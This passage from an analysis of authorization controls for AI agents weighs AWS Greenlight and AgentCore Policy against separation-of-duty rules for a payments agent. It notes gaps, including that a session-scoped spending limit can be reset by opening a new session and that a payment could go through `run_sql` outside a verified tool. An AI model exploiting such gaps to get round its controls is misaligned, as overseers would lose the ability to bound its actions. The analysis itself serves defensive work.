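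Bice's version is the right one for R1. A proof about `release_payment` doesn't cover a payment that A2 makes through `run_sql`, and it doesn't show that a drafted rule means what the department intended.

Garman also argued from error rates, saying that an agent that goes wrong in 0.1 percent of steps has only about a 35 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The figure is closer to 37 percent (0.999 to the power of 1,000), assuming that errors are independent and a single error spoils the task. This is a good argument for checking each call, but a rule engine catches only errors that break a rule. If A2 pays a genuine invoice from the wrong vendor, and nobody involved had a conflict, R1 to R3 will allow the payment.

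Drafting rules from past behaviour risks turning exceptions into general rules. ITWeb reports that Greenlight infers rules from agents' past actions, including rules that nobody wrote down. At Dana's small branch, the logs would show her entering and paying her own invoices every week. A model could treat that as normal practice and propose a rule that permits it without the spending limits or the director's review. Whoever approves the draft needs to know which habits in the logs were exceptions.

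### What organizations have switched on

There is little public evidence that companies use any of these products to separate duties. ITWeb lists more than a dozen companies "looking to use" Greenlight, among them Delta Air Lines, Salesforce and PwC. LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, wants to check its agents against thousands of lending policies and record the reason for each decision. These are plans for a preview product, and ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight* notes that AWS hasn't published prices yet.

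The survey evidence comes from a 2026 report by Kiteworks, a data-security vendor, cited in TechRepublic's *AWS Rex Is a Big Step for Agentic AI Security*. In the report, 63 percent of organizations could not enforce limits on the purposes for which agents act, 60 percent could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent, and 55 percent could not isolate AI systems from the wider network. Kiteworks sells products to close these gaps, so it has an interest in them. The figures measure only what organizations are able to do, and a company that can enforce limits may not have switched them on. A limit on an agent's purposes also differs from R1.

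*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a more independent source, reviews 89 research papers, standards and other primary sources from 2023 to mid-2026 and excludes vendor marketing. It examines whether each important action by an agent can be traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated, and can be challenged afterwards. It concludes that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

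They compared existing mechanisms, including identity and access management, with seven requirements. The main gaps were runtime enforcement and "aggregation bounds", limits on the combined effect of a series of separately permitted calls. Separation of duty also concerns combined effects, because entering INV-7 and paying it are both ordinary actions unless the same person does both.

AgentCore's temporal policies partly close the second gap. In AWS's example, an agent makes transfers of 1,000 each under a limit of 3,000 in five minutes. The engine allows two and blocks the third because it would reach the limit. But the total covers only one session, so a caller can reset it by starting a new one. Enforcing the 2,000-euro monthly limit at Dana's branch would also require tracking transfers for longer than 24 hours.

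A customer's statement that it uses AgentCore Policy would not show that it enforces its rules either, since they could all be in `LOG_ONLY` mode. Before choosing a product, the department could ask the vendor to refer it to a customer that enforces a rule like R1, then ask that customer how many payments the rule refused last month and how many people it wrongly stopped.
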